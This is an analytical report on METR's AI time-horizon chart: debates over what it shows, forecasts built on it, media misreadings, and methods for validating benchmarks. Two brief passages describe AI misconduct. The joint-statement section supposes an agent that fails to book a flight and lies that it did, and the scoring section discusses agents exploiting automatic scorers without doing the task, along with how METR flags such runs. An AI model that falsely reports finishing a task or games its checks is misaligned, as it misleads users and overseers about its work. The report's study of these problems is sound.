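*Interpreting the METR time horizons post* takes a position between the two camps. It says AI may be able to do month-long software tasks by 2030 but will probably struggle in other areas, where it may also improve more slowly. It compares this to manufacturing, where costs fall at a predictable rate as production grows, but the rate differs from product to product. METR's results for computer use and self-driving give some support for both weaker performance and slower improvement outside software.

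### What the two camps agree on

Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025).

They agreed that by 2027 or 2028, AI could outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark that leading developers were citing in their technical reports. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. An AI agent might do well on average but occasionally fail in ways no travel agent would, for example by getting lost on the website and then lying that it had booked the ticket.

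Both camps see a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but they disagree about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a system could repair software in a test better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. AI 2027 accepts that the gap is important but considers it smaller. It cites RE-Bench and HCAST, the sources of METR's longer tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

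Both camps therefore expected high scores, so we can't tell from high scores alone which of them is right. They said they were working together on measures that could distinguish between their views.

### Rejecting the chart

Witkin goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that METR's chart provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace office workers or endanger humanity, and that people should look for better evidence instead of trying to correct the chart. He objects to how METR recruited and paid the people it timed, and argues that the flaws compound in unpredictable ways.

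Readers challenged this in the comments on Transformer, which published Witkin's article. One argued that the chart clearly contains some information and so shouldn't be ignored, and suggested that Witkin write down testable predictions. Witkin replied that the chart shouldn't change anyone's mind at all, because the noise makes any change no better than a coin toss. He conceded that the chart is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but said that nobody doubts this.

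Another reader argued that the hours on the chart hardly matter if growth is exponential. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* had made a similar defence, citing exponential trends in other data and six years of earlier results. Witkin answers that the other benchmarks share METR's problems. Many rely on estimated human times, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for them.

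He is right that several benchmarks with the same flaws are not independent confirmations, but his conclusion is too strong. Even a tenfold error in the longer human times would lengthen the long-run doubling time only from about 7 months to 10, so we would still know something about how fast horizons grow.

Witkin also uses METR's evidence selectively. He notes that no system in METR's paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are the most realistic. The figure usefully qualifies the headline horizons, but he omits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. That finding counts against his claim that the chart provides no information about the speed of progress.

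### Kwa's list of misreadings

Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of METR's paper, agrees with the critics about many of the uses people make of it. Besides the mistake of reading a horizon as the time AI can work alone, his note for METR lists these misreadings, among others:

| Misreading | Kwa's correction |
|---|---|
| The estimate is precise | For Claude Opus 4.5, he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 |
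| One horizon applies to all work | Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about 2 minutes |
| People can delegate any task shorter than the horizon | Some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time |
| Doubling the horizon doubles the amount of automation | Failures may become rarer but more complicated, so each takes a person longer to fix |
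| The 20% and 80% horizons are separate evidence | They come from the same curve, and doing better on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon |
| A horizon of months or years has a clear meaning | METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work of that length involves other people |

Several of these corrections concern what follows from a given horizon. To work out how much AI speeds up research, Kwa would want to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the job by hand. The chart shows none of this. It is also unclear whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the feedback a manager gives an employee. METR's self-contained tasks can't show which.

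Kwa still stands by the long-run trend on software and research tasks, in which the horizon doubles every six or seven months, and by the paper's extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030. He considers these more important than the horizon of any single system.

METR contributed to the misreadings. As Witkin points out, the summary of its 2025 blog post describes the measure as the length of tasks that AI agents "can complete", without mentioning the 50% success rate. Kwa's list came out about ten months after that post, when the chart had already spread far beyond the people likely to read a technical note.

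### The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour on the same suite. Ignoring the uncertainty in that earlier estimate, the interval implies these growth rates:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5-fold | 5.0 months |
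| 12 hours | 12-fold | 3.3 months |
| 66 hours | 66-fold | 2.0 months |

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project counted Opus 4.6 among the results that continued the fast trend, but didn't give the interval for that result. Even the low end of the interval supports the claim that growth was fast, since it implies a doubling time of five months, compared with seven in METR's original paper. It gives less support to Kokotajlo's recent revision from 5.5 months to 4, because five months is closer to his old estimate. The forecasters also drew on other systems and on METR's larger suite, so the omission doesn't invalidate the revision, but readers needed the interval to judge how certain the new estimate was.

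Cotra gave the interval, said she did not take the 12 hours literally, and still concluded that she had underestimated AI. Her main reason was that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. This is the most careful of the readings because that count doesn't depend on where a fitted curve crosses 50%, though it does depend on the estimated lengths of the tasks.

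Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much the same whether METR's estimate was 5 hours or 66. Neither figure shows whether a company could hand over a whole job to AI, or how long it would take to reorganize its work around AI. Errors in METR's chart therefore don't undermine the argument, but the chart can't do much to confirm it either.

Witkin wrote his article before Opus 4.6 came out, but by his reasoning even the wide interval is too narrow, because it leaves out errors in the human times. That criticism is fair, though it does not make the result worthless. Even if specialists needed only a fifth of the recorded time, each of the 14 tasks would still have taken them more than an hour and a half, and Opus 4.6 could do them at least occasionally.

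Wide error bars are also not evidence that progress has stopped. Lewis notes that claiming AI is "hitting the wall" requires a scale with equal steps, just as claiming exponential growth does.

Kwa's note also predates Opus 4.6, but his advice on Opus 4.5 applies even more strongly to Opus 4.6, which has a wider interval. A difference of 10% or 20% between two leading systems means little, and a single time horizon is most useful as one point in a long trend. Barry's recalculations in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) support this advice.

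### What would count against each reading

The forecasters' case would weaken if horizons kept doubling while agents' success on a fixed sample of real research assignments barely rose. Naam argues that company records already show something like this, although changes in what researchers delegate make those records hard to interpret. The forecasters' case would also weaken if AI companies automated most of their research tasks but their models improved no faster than before, after accounting for growth in computing power. The forecasters' latest prediction will have been wrong if human researchers are still essential at the leading companies at the end of 2027, unless there has been a deliberate slowdown.

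In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything is developed and deployed within the next decade. They have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks in most office jobs would not cause a sudden change. If a company automated nearly all its research tasks and soon afterwards both dismissed most of its researchers and made much faster progress, that would be strong evidence against his prediction and an earlier sign that the broader view may be wrong.

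Researchers could test Witkin's objection by timing a larger and more varied group of specialists on the same tasks, without paying them by the hour. He expects that completion times would fall by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones, and growth would look much slower. If times fell by about the same factor at every length, the doubling time would hardly change and his case against the trend would largely fail.

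The same experiment could count against METR. Kwa's defence of the slope depends on errors in the human times being small compared with the range of task lengths, but that range is much narrower for the recent, faster trend than for the trend since 2019. For the newest and longest tasks, Kinniment and colleagues rely mostly on estimated times. If people finished the tasks estimated to take a week in two days, while the one-day tasks still took them a full day, more than one of the most recent doublings would disappear.

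## Forecasts and public expectations of the speed of progress

Several forecasts based on METR's chart are now old enough to compare with later measurements. Predictions of the time horizon are the easiest to check because they include both a number and a date.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

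By early March she considered this much too low. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so a horizon of 24 hours in December would have meant only one doubling in ten months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, which required a doubling about every 3.3 months. The revision depended heavily on the 12-hour estimate, as extrapolating from the lower end of METR's confidence interval shows:

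| Doubling time | December horizon, starting from 12 hours | December horizon, starting from 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 32 hours | 14 hours |
| 4 months | 68 hours | 30 hours |

In November, METR used its new suite, TH2, to estimate GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. But most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. If they shared an error as large as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered for METR's earlier data, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. An error that large could mean either that even Cotra's January median was too high or that her March guess was nearly right.

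Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. That month, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He later raised his expectations again.

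The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. Greenblatt thought the faster growth could reflect a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, and expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 15 hours by November 2026, or about 24 hours if the starting point is its higher estimate on TH1.1. Both are well short of 40 hours, so his forecast looks too slow, but the size of the gap depends on the suite.

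After Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 by ten percentage points, a reader asked whether he was making too much of one model, which OpenAI might have built to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. By April 2026 he had raised the estimate by almost 15 points, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it at just under 30%.

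### *AI 2027* and its published curve

The scenario *AI 2027* included an accelerating curve for METR's 80% horizon. A commenter in tdo's thread noted in August 2025 that the curve showed four hours at the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the model behind the scenario.

However, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the published curve contained an error. They found that the measured 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. The 0.66 figure is the fair score for the forecast that readers saw. The 1.04 figure suggests that the underlying model did better, though the forecasters chose that trajectory for comparison after the results were in.

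Other predictions in the scenario were less accurate. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python repair tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, across all the quantitative predictions, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

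These percentages depend on how the graders combine the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures.

The title also led some readers to treat 2027 as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI might arrive decades after that year but can't arrive before the forecast is made.

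### Dates for automating research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group attributes the change partly to its switch to TH1.1, which uses a new set of tasks. TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which would bring a date ten doublings away forward by about 11 months.

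By August, the three forecasters' dates were as follows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters agree much more about the earliest plausible date than about the latest. If no Automated Coder exists at the end of 2028, that will count against Kokotajlo's forecast but hardly at all against Lifland's.

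The group's November forecast that AI will replace human AI researchers in 2027 is based mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the horizon chart played little part in it. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

The case for the 2027 date uses several simple extrapolations, whose results range from July 2027 to mid-2028. But much of their input comes from Anthropic or from METR's study of it, including staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. If Anthropic's figures are unrepresentative or too high, several of the extrapolations will be wrong at the same time.

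Cotra also drew a strong conclusion from METR's assessment. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If AI doubled the overall pace without faster growth in compute, she estimates that algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that experiments and research labour matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

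With the same computing power for experiments, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The four-to-nine range assumes that labour has an exponent of one half, and would fall to roughly three to five if the exponent were two thirds.

### What a correct forecast shows

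A forecast of METR's chart predicts the number METR will report. People usually care more about what AI will be able to do, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Whether forecasts for 2025 overestimated or underestimated AI progress depends on the measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. The benchmark result is also ambiguous, because faulty tests may have hidden some of the models' ability.

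Naam compared *AI 2027* with company records instead of a benchmark. At 80% success, the scenario's horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. These ratios are only about three times as large as those Naam found for benchmark-based estimates, so most of the error came from the gap between benchmarks and real work. Even a perfect forecast of the benchmark would have given a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one, though weaker performance probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

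A suite of mostly software tasks that a program can check measures the work on which AI improves fastest, so forecasters who apply its trend to other work will expect too much. Greenblatt's April forecast shows how much the kind of task matters. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. That doesn't contradict METR's 40 hours, because TH2 has a broader mix of tasks.

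### Forecasts that a saturated suite can't settle

A saturated suite causes the opposite error by hiding progress beyond its hardest tasks. Without TH2, the highest result METR could have reported in December was "more than 16 hours", the limit of reliable measurement on TH1.1. That would have been consistent with Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours, her 80th percentile of 40 and her later guess of 100. A real increase from 20 hours to 100 would have barely shown on the chart, and a reader relying on it alone might have concluded that progress had stalled.

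Cotra doubted that METR could create enough new tasks of a similar kind to measure the best systems through the end of the year, and her guess of 100 hours was for the horizon METR would find if it could measure it. Greenblatt thought METR's suite might stop working beyond about eight hours, and he asked readers to imagine longer and harder tasks drawn from roughly the same distribution.

Replacing the suite makes a result possible, but it can also start a dispute over whether that result counts, because a forecaster whose number turns out wrong can reasonably reply that METR measured something slightly different. Kinniment and colleagues published TH2 only six weeks before Cotra's deadline, which left little time to settle such questions in advance.

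A forecaster can reduce the ambiguity by stating which suite will determine the outcome, what happens if METR replaces it, and whether a result of "more than 16 hours" counts as reaching 24 hours. Forecasting the doubling time as well as the level also helps, because the doubling time depends much less on the choice of statistical method.

### How the chart spread

Newspapers and newsletters, including the *New York Times*, brought the chart to an audience far beyond AI researchers, and some writers called it "the most important chart in the world". Much of the wider discussion left out the conditions needed to interpret the numbers.

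Within weeks, people on social media were applying the result of METR's paper to tasks in general, although the paper limited it to software. Marcus objected to this in *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 critique, and wrote that none of the posts he had seen mentioned that software might be a special case.

The 50% success rate matters just as much. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the example of a system that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time. This could be transformative for a researcher who checks everything and discards the failures, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers and might need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. On METR's curve, with a β of 0.8, a 16-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 24 minutes at 95% and about 10 seconds at 99.9%. The last figure is far beyond what METR's suite can establish, but it shows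 how much information a headline leaves out when it omits the success rate.

Some coverage reported the uncertainty but misread it. The newsletter Natural20 reported METR's original 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 and presented the upper limit of the confidence interval, which "stretches up to 98 hours", as a further reason for alarm. But a wide interval means that METR knows less about the system, and the true horizon could equally be much shorter than 14.5 hours. Natural20 also described nearly two days of expert labour as "replaced in a single AI session", which a 50% success rate doesn't support.

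MIT Technology Review published two articles in 2026 about how people misread METR's chart. The first, in February, called it the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that "people are reading too much into the graph", according to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson then wrote his own list of myths about the chart and concluded that AI's future will probably be more chaotic than sceptics believe and less economically important than most enthusiasts predict. METR recommended the magazine's article as "particularly nuanced", so the chart's creators and its more careful critics agreed on much of what people had misunderstood.

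The second article came out in November, on the day METR released TH2. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized the article and lost some of the same details. The summary omits the 50% threshold and gives the original chart's doubling time as four months. METR's 2025 paper reported seven months, and four is closer to the recent trend. A reader who confused the two would miss the evidence that progress has sped up.

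Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to Cotra. The time-horizon chart can't confirm this claim because the claim is about Anthropic's overall progress. METR's assessment can help, but investors can't use it to check the claim because parts of it are redacted.

### What the public and experts expected

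Most people seem to have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated it the most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

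Todd includes his own forecasting mistakes. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. But his projections of AI capabilities for the end of 2026 turned out to be too modest.

*AI 2027* is an exception to Todd's pattern, since it came from outside the AI companies and still predicted faster progress than occurred. The survey respondents who overestimated SWE-bench scores but underestimated revenue are harder to classify. Any ranking of forecasters therefore depends partly on which outcomes it includes.

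Todd's comparison also doesn't show what shaped people's expectations. Someone who underestimated AI may never have seen METR's chart, or may have seen it and not believed it. Press coverage doesn't show what readers concluded either. To measure the chart's influence, researchers would need to show it to a random half of a group and then ask everyone when they expect AI to do particular jobs.

The same kind of experiment could test Witkin's claim that METR's work would have had less impact if METR had publicized the low success rates on its messier tasks. Researchers could show one group those rates and another group METR's familiar rising trend line, then compare the two groups' forecasts.

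## How a benchmark should be validated

Validating a benchmark means gathering evidence that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. This involves checking what the tasks cover, whether they are scored correctly, whether the results are repeatable, how they relate to results on other benchmarks, whether they predict performance outside the test, and whether old and new scores are comparable. Which checks matter most depends on the claim. For example, comparability over time is necessary for charting progress but not for an employer choosing between two current systems.

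### How often builders check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, they used a small language model to cut these to 522, and 29 specialists chose the final 445.

The specialists answered a fixed set of questions about how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. One specialist coded each paper, and two independently coded a random sample of 46. Their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

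| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain | 27% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, meaning that experts disagree about what the term covers.

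Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for systems that have seen the tasks in training, compare systems statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Their advice to compare results on a new benchmark with results on the one it adapts is the most relevant to a chart of progress.

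The review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies and non-profits publish themselves.

### The content of the tasks

A builder can check a benchmark's content by listing the tasks it should represent, sampling from them at random or in fixed proportions, and asking specialists who didn't write the tasks what is missing.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, largely passes validation. According to Bean and colleagues, its builders described the skill being tested and the type of problem, gave question writers varied starting points, and had people test the questions before release. A benchmark of general arithmetic that reused questions from the AIME mathematics exam would fail. The exam bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score wouldn't predict how well a system handles larger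 numbers.

METR's suite is harder to judge. It has no rigid selection criteria or written definition of the task pool, so nobody can check how well the tasks represent that pool.

### The correctness of the scoring

An automatic scorer can accept bad work or reject good work. If it accepts a share a of failures and rejects a share r of successes, a system with a true success rate of p will appear to have a rate of

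p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If a benchmark marks 5% of correct answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers correct, a system with a true success rate of 50% still scores 50%, but one with a true rate of 95% scores 90.5%. Scoring errors can therefore cancel out for a middling system and still understate a strong system's ability.

Before testing any AI system, builders can run the scorer on correct solutions written in several ways, and on empty or deliberately broken ones. Afterwards, people who haven't seen the automatic scores can grade a random sample of runs. If they check 100 passing runs and find no mistakes, probably fewer than 3% of passing runs were wrongly accepted. An audit of this kind found that many of SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected correct solutions.

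Agents may also exploit the scorer without doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and decide the scores. This procedure can't show how many exploits were missed, but METR could estimate the number by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged successes.

People could check every run on the longest tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so six runs on each make at most 186 runs per system.

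### Repeatability

A second team using the same benchmark should get similar results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier benchmarking project, for three models and 14 benchmarks that both had tested. On ten benchmarks, the two projects ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four, where a program scored free-form answers by exact match, the average correlation was only 0.25.

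The likely cause was formatting. HELM's prompts included worked examples, while Desai and colleagues' prompts didn't. With only three models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so neither average is precise. But if a benchmark marks correct answers wrong because of their layout, its builder can fix that.

Agents are harder to test consistently because their results also depend on their tools and budgets. METR first tries each model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set, so that it doesn't tune the scaffold to the test tasks.

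Choosing a scaffold for each model avoids underrating a model that works badly with a particular scaffold, but it makes it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the scaffold. To help with this, evaluators could give every system the same development tasks, tuning time and budget per run, and run each one with a standard scaffold that never changes. METR checks afterwards whether the model had a large enough budget. If evaluators raise the budget for one system, they should rerun the systems they compare it with at the new budget.

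### Structure

Scores on a benchmark should agree closely with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less closely with scores on tests of different abilities. Desai and colleagues looked for both patterns in the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests they should answer, passed a validation check. Its results were much more similar to those of other tests of excessive refusal than to those of tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

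The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, failed validation as a measure of bias because it correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

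In one part of the study, scoring method predicted how similar two benchmarks' results were about twice as well as the ability they were supposed to test did. The clearest divide was between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others. METR's suite and many of the benchmarks used to confirm its trend rely on software tests or fixed answers, so part of their agreement may come from how they are scored.

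### When two validity tests disagree

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that a general score doesn't. The data come from a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. The main analysis uses 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of them economic.

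Zhu's structural test uses factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu first removed the part of each score that release date predicted, since newer models tend to do better on everything. The test is whether the economic benchmarks then form a factor of their own. Under a rule fixed in advance, a factor counts only if it explains more variation than random data would be likely to produce.

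Only one general factor met that standard, so the economic benchmarks failed. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, but none of the usual rules supported that many.

The predictive test hides one benchmark at a time and predicts each configuration's score on it from the other 11. One prediction uses the plain average of those 11 scores, and another uses the three factors. If the factors predict better, the benchmarks contain information that a single general score misses. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the factors explained 81%.

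| Economic benchmark | Structural test | Predictive test | Reduction in squared error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Fails | Passes | 0.026 (0.010 to 0.044) |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Fails | Barely passes | 0.028 (0.001 to 0.056) |
| τ³-Banking | Fails | Passes | 0.056 (0.008 to 0.103) |
| τ²-Bench | Fails | Inconclusive | 0.038 (−0.011 to 0.086) |

The three factors predicted better than the single average with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu relies on the linear methods because they predicted better than the tree-based ones, but had not specified in the advance plan which methods to use. Zhu also never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, so some of them may have helped to predict the others.

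The two tests can disagree because a second factor has to explain substantial variation to stand out in a sample of 96, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be clear in the same sample. The factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the information a single score misses isn't specifically economic.

When a benchmark passes only the predictive test, Zhu supports reporting its score separately but not treating it as a measure of a distinct ability. A benchmark that fails both tests is probably measuring general progress again. The exception is a test of a wholly new ability, which might fail the predictive test because nothing else on the leaderboard resembles it. Its builder would need evidence from outside the leaderboard.

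### Predicting performance outside the test

Zhu's predictive test uses benchmarks only to predict other benchmarks. To fully check predictive validity, researchers have to compare scores with results from real work.

Most measures of AI rise over time, so a benchmark could correlate strongly with usefulness across systems from 2023 to 2026 even if it had little to do with the work. In Zhu's data, release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in economic scores. A fairer test would compare systems released within a few months of each other, record the predictions before anyone measures the outcomes, and check whether the benchmark predicts those outcomes better than release date does.

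A few systems aren't enough to validate a benchmark. If ten systems show a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark scores and performance on real work, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for several kinds of work or several generations of systems.

SWE-bench Verified partly passed this kind of check in METR's study, where maintainers' approval rose with the automatic scores, but more slowly. The Epoch Capabilities Index did not predict the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's own work. Company records could provide many more comparisons, but companies may withhold the details, as Anthropic did after METR assessed the company.

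### Five questions for a scale in human time

A time horizon needs further checks because it converts ability into minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any scale that ties ability to an outside quantity such as human time. The answers below draw on several analyses of METR's data.

| Question | Answer for METR's suite |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the real tasks of interest? | Only partly, since Kwa and colleagues found an average of 3.2 "messy" features per task and estimated 9 to 15 for writing a good research paper |
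| Do one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well? | Not always, since Barry found that Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on four optimization tasks |
| Does human time have a consistent meaning, and is it accurate? | Not accurate enough for exact horizons, since ErnestScribbler found that a plausible shared error would change them by a factor of 2.3 |
| Does human time predict difficulty for AI? | Yes overall, since it explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates in Kwa and colleagues' data |
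| Does the same multiple of human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale? | No, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes |

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the first three questions have favourable answers and test only the last two. They estimate how difficult each task is for AI and plot this against the time humans take to complete it. Human time is a useful predictor where the curve is at least as steep as it would be if human time explained half of the variation in difficulty. Where the steepness changes, equal steps on METR's chart stop being comparable.

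Human time can fail this test even when a single scale of difficulty works well. The builder can then look for a better outside quantity, which Nguyen and Fithian suggest robotics may need.

### Linking versions with anchor tasks

Exam boards often replace questions but still want to compare students from different years. One solution is to repeat some questions, called anchors, in both years' exams. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder. If they also do worse on the anchors, the students are probably weaker.

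AI suites could use anchor tasks in the same way. The builder would keep some tasks unchanged, estimate the difficulty of every task in each version, and calculate

shift = average anchor difficulty in the old version − average anchor difficulty in the new version

To put the new ability scores on the old scale, the builder subtracts the anchors' average difficulty on the new scale from their average on the old one and adds the difference to each score. For example, if the anchors average 1.0 on the old scale and 0.2 on the new one, the builder adds 0.8. If one anchor seems to have become much easier while the others haven't, developers may have trained on it, and the builder should drop it.

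Two benchmark suites can be linked through anchor tasks, which appear in both, or through AI systems tested on both. Anchor tasks have an advantage because developers withdraw old systems. A withdrawn system can't be tested on a new suite, but its results on the anchor tasks are already recorded.

TH1.1 has plenty of potential anchors. It kept 155 of TH1's tasks, and 115 of them have the same definition. Even if all 66 very short tasks are among those 115, 49 longer ones would remain. Tasks whose human times METR revised can still serve as anchors, because the revision doesn't change what the AI system has to do.

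Anchor tasks must use the same instructions and scoring in both versions, and they should resemble the rest of the suite in subject and difficulty. They also quickly become too easy to provide much information about stronger systems. With a β of 0.8, GPT-5 should succeed about 96% of the time on a task at the horizon of the first GPT-4, where GPT-4 succeeds half the time.

Each new version therefore needs some harder anchors, which link it only to the previous version. The errors in these links accumulate. If they are independent and equally large, the total error after four links is twice the error of a single link.

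Anchors must also stay secret for longer than other tasks. METR already requires outside companies that run open models for its evaluations not to keep any data from its private tasks.

This method links ability scores, but the human times have to be linked separately. When METR asks experts to estimate how long new tasks take, it could include old tasks that people have already been timed on. If the experts overestimate those by a factor of two, they probably overestimate similar new tasks too, and METR could correct for that. The correction is less trustworthy for week-long tasks if all the timed tasks take less than a day.

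### Held-back tasks

Benchmark builders can check whether exposure to a suite has inflated scores by writing more tasks than they need and keeping a random subset private. Later, they test the same system on both the public and private tasks. A system that has seen neither set should score about the same on both.

GSM8K failed a similar check. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues consider a likely sign that the originals had appeared in training data.

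In a small suite, this check detects only large effects. If each part has 78 tasks and results vary as much as GPT-5's did near its horizon, the gap between a system's scores on the two parts would have to be about 19 percentage points for the check to detect it reliably. Evaluators can improve the check by comparing that gap with the gaps for systems released before the suite, because any difference in difficulty between the two parts affects those systems too.

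This check, like Barry's comparison of public and private tasks, can't detect training on the same topics, which is the main concern of *How to game the METR plot*. To detect that, the builder needs held-back tasks on new topics, along with human results to show whether those topics are simply harder.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A plan for a trend analysis should specify which systems count, when the trend starts, which curve to fit, and what to do if the suite changes. Changing the starting year alone greatly changes the growth rate on TH1.1, so an analyst who picks the year after seeing the results can choose which growth rate to report.

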